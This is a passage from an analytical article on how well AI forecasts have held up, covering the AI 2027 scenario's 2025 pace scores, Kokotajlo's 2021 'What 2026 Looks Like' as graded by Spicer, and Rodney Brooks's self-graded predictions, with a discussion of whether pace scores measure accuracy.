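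OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June, about two months later. OpenAI's reached that level by October, after about six months, so it grew at 2/6, or 33%, of the scenario's pace. This result is rough because the dates are only precise to the month, and counting three months instead of two would raise it to 50%.

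This formula doesn't work if reality hasn't reached the predicted level yet. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or 19% of the predicted progress. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

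For coding, the AI 2027 forecasters also used the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, here 80%, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. They report that it grew at 104% of the pace predicted by a central version of their forecasting model, but at 66% of the pace predicted by the curve they originally published, which contained an error. An outside grader would probably use the published curve, since that was the prediction readers saw.

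A forecaster's change of mind can affect a grade, as it did with the lowest score. The scenario estimated uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up research on AI software. After it came out, METR reported a trial in which experienced programmers took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them. The AI Futures Project told readers that its estimate for early 2025 had therefore been too high, and that its estimate for late 2025 was about what it had originally believed for the start of the year. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the authors said this revision was the main reason a 17% figure for uplift was so low.

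Suppose forecasters thought that AI made research 1.15 times as fast in January and would make it 1.5 times as fast by December. They later decide that the true figures were 1.0 and 1.2. Measured from their original starting point, progress was 0.05 of the predicted 0.35, or 14%. Measured from the corrected starting point, it was 0.20 of the predicted 0.35, or 57%. The 14% figure combines their error about the starting point with their error about the speed of change.

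### From 15 quantities to one number

Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the 15 quantities into categories and averaged the categories, which gave results from 58% to 66%, or roughly 65%. Averaging the 15 quantities directly gave higher figures, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, which was mostly on pace, and Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't want these to dominate. That choice makes sense because most of their uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power.

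A note in July 2026 raised the overall figure to about 75%, and an estimate in August put it at 70–90%. Financial measures probably account for part of the rise. In the exchange on Second Thoughts, the author said that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since the grading and that valuation had roughly caught up. But the rise from 65% to 75% is no larger than the difference the choice of average made in February, so the two figures are comparable only if the authors calculated them the same way.

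In the scenario, rapid progress begins about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after 32 months (21/0.65), in December 2027. Stretching the rest of the scenario in the same way puts superintelligence in mid-2029. At 75%, the two dates would be about August 2027 and December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, so in February they moved the 65% dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

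*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* also assessed the scenario's qualitative descriptions and found most of them on pace. Some were easy to get right, and it acknowledges that one long passage about how companies train models was already true when the scenario was published. Others were wrong. For example, the scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but the real lead was closer to zero to two months. One reader noted that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned, meaning that it reliably has the goals its developers intended, until something goes wrong.

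### Kokotajlo's earlier scenario

People took *AI 2027* seriously partly because of *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, the year before ChatGPT. It describes what he expected to happen in AI each year from 2022 to 2026. Jonny Spicer, who had also tried to automate Arb's grading, marked its predictions for the first three years in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (Spicer, 2025), using Arb's categories.

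| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong | Hit rate, counting only "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

Spicer reports totals of 8 ambiguous and 6 wrong predictions, but a reader pointed out that his yearly figures add up to 9 and 7. On Arb's scale, where a right prediction gets 2 points and an ambiguous one gets 1, Spicer gives Kokotajlo an average of 1.43, though the table implies 1.34. Both averages are well above the 0.82 he cites for Asimov. He calls the comparison somewhat unfair because Asimov's predictions were made an average of 36 years ahead. Kokotajlo's were made one to three years ahead, and his hit rate fell each year.

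Spicer spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition, with an occasional search. He changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author on *AI 2027*, who hadn't checked them all carefully. One of the predictions that most impressed Spicer was that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. A reader noticed that the model he had cited as evidence used about 14 times fewer. The score was still reasonable, because another model, trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, fitted the prediction much better.

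Scott Alexander also praised the 2021 scenario when he introduced *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote. He said Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed exceptions. Kokotajlo had predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. The restrictions came in late 2022, and AI won at Diplomacy the same year. Spicer likewise thought the scenario underestimated what AI would be able to do. *AI 2027* has so far predicted progress that is too fast, so adding a fixed delay to all of Kokotajlo's predictions wouldn't have corrected both scenarios.

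### Whether a pace score measures accuracy

A pace score measures how late a scenario is, assuming that events are following it at all. If revenue moves at 130% of the predicted pace and coding ability doesn't improve, the average is 65%, the same as if both had moved at 65%. In the first case an essential part of the scenario isn't happening, while in the second the scenario is happening slowly. The separate scores are therefore more informative than the average. In February they ranged from well under 50% to slightly above 100%.

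The method also makes it hard for a scenario to fail. Someone who recalculates the pace every year and extends the remaining wait can always say the scenario is on its way, much as Kurzweil's defenders say everything takes twice as long. The 65% figure is a test only if the dates it implied in February 2026 stay fixed. If the scenario is simply running slow, its pace should also stay about the same from one grading to the next. A rising pace could mean that AI progress is speeding up or that the graders are measuring different quantities.

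Even a steady pace might be weak evidence of when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that two people can expect the same benchmark scores but disagree about that date because one thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it. Most of *AI 2027*'s boldest claims are about 2027, and Lifland and Kokotajlo doubt that anyone will be highly confident by the end of 2026 about whether the rapid progress it predicts will begin on time.

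### What the self-grades can show

Forecasters know what they meant by their predictions and have a reason to keep checking them, but they also decide how to read them after learning what happened. Brooks and the AI Futures Project both report errors, which is a sign of honesty, but these are mostly the errors that do the least damage to their arguments. When Brooks is too optimistic, this supports his view that technology takes longer than people expect. When events run behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project can keep the story and move the dates. A technology that arrived earlier than Brooks predicted would weaken his case more, which is why the Waymo mark matters, and a stalled trend would do the same to *AI 2027*.

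Nobody seems to have independently regraded either record in full. A newspaper column quoted in Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* called most of Brooks's predictions "spot-on", but it repeated his own count of 14. *AI 2027* has a better comparison, because other forecasters predicted some of the same quantities in a survey about AI in 2025. They expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Like the self-grade, the survey shows that coding scores rose more slowly than people expected. It also suggests *AI 2027*'s revenue forecast was unusually good.

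Brooks and *AI 2027* rarely predicted the same things, so comparing their grades doesn't show who is right about AI. AI companies' revenue can grow faster than almost anyone expected while robots still can't carry a parcel up the front steps. Brooks warns against confusing how fast research moves with how fast a technology spreads, and he acknowledges real progress in AI coding assistants.

Brooks and the AI Futures Project have both left their old dates visible. Brooks hasn't edited his original predictions since 2018, and he puts his new opinions beside them. For example, he gave 2032 as the earliest date for people on Mars, and now seriously doubts that anyone will land there before 2040. In July 2026 he dropped the long tables of comments from his yearly reviews but kept the predictions and their original dates. The AI Futures Project says its timelines got longer during 2025, and in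 January 2026 it published a post explaining how they had changed. By February, Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

Brooks's newest predictions will be harder to grade. In 2025 he made five predictions about what will happen by 2036, without giving a date for any particular event. One is that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands. He adds that it could improve markedly and still be pathetic, so a grader in 2036 will have to decide how much dexterity would prove him wrong.
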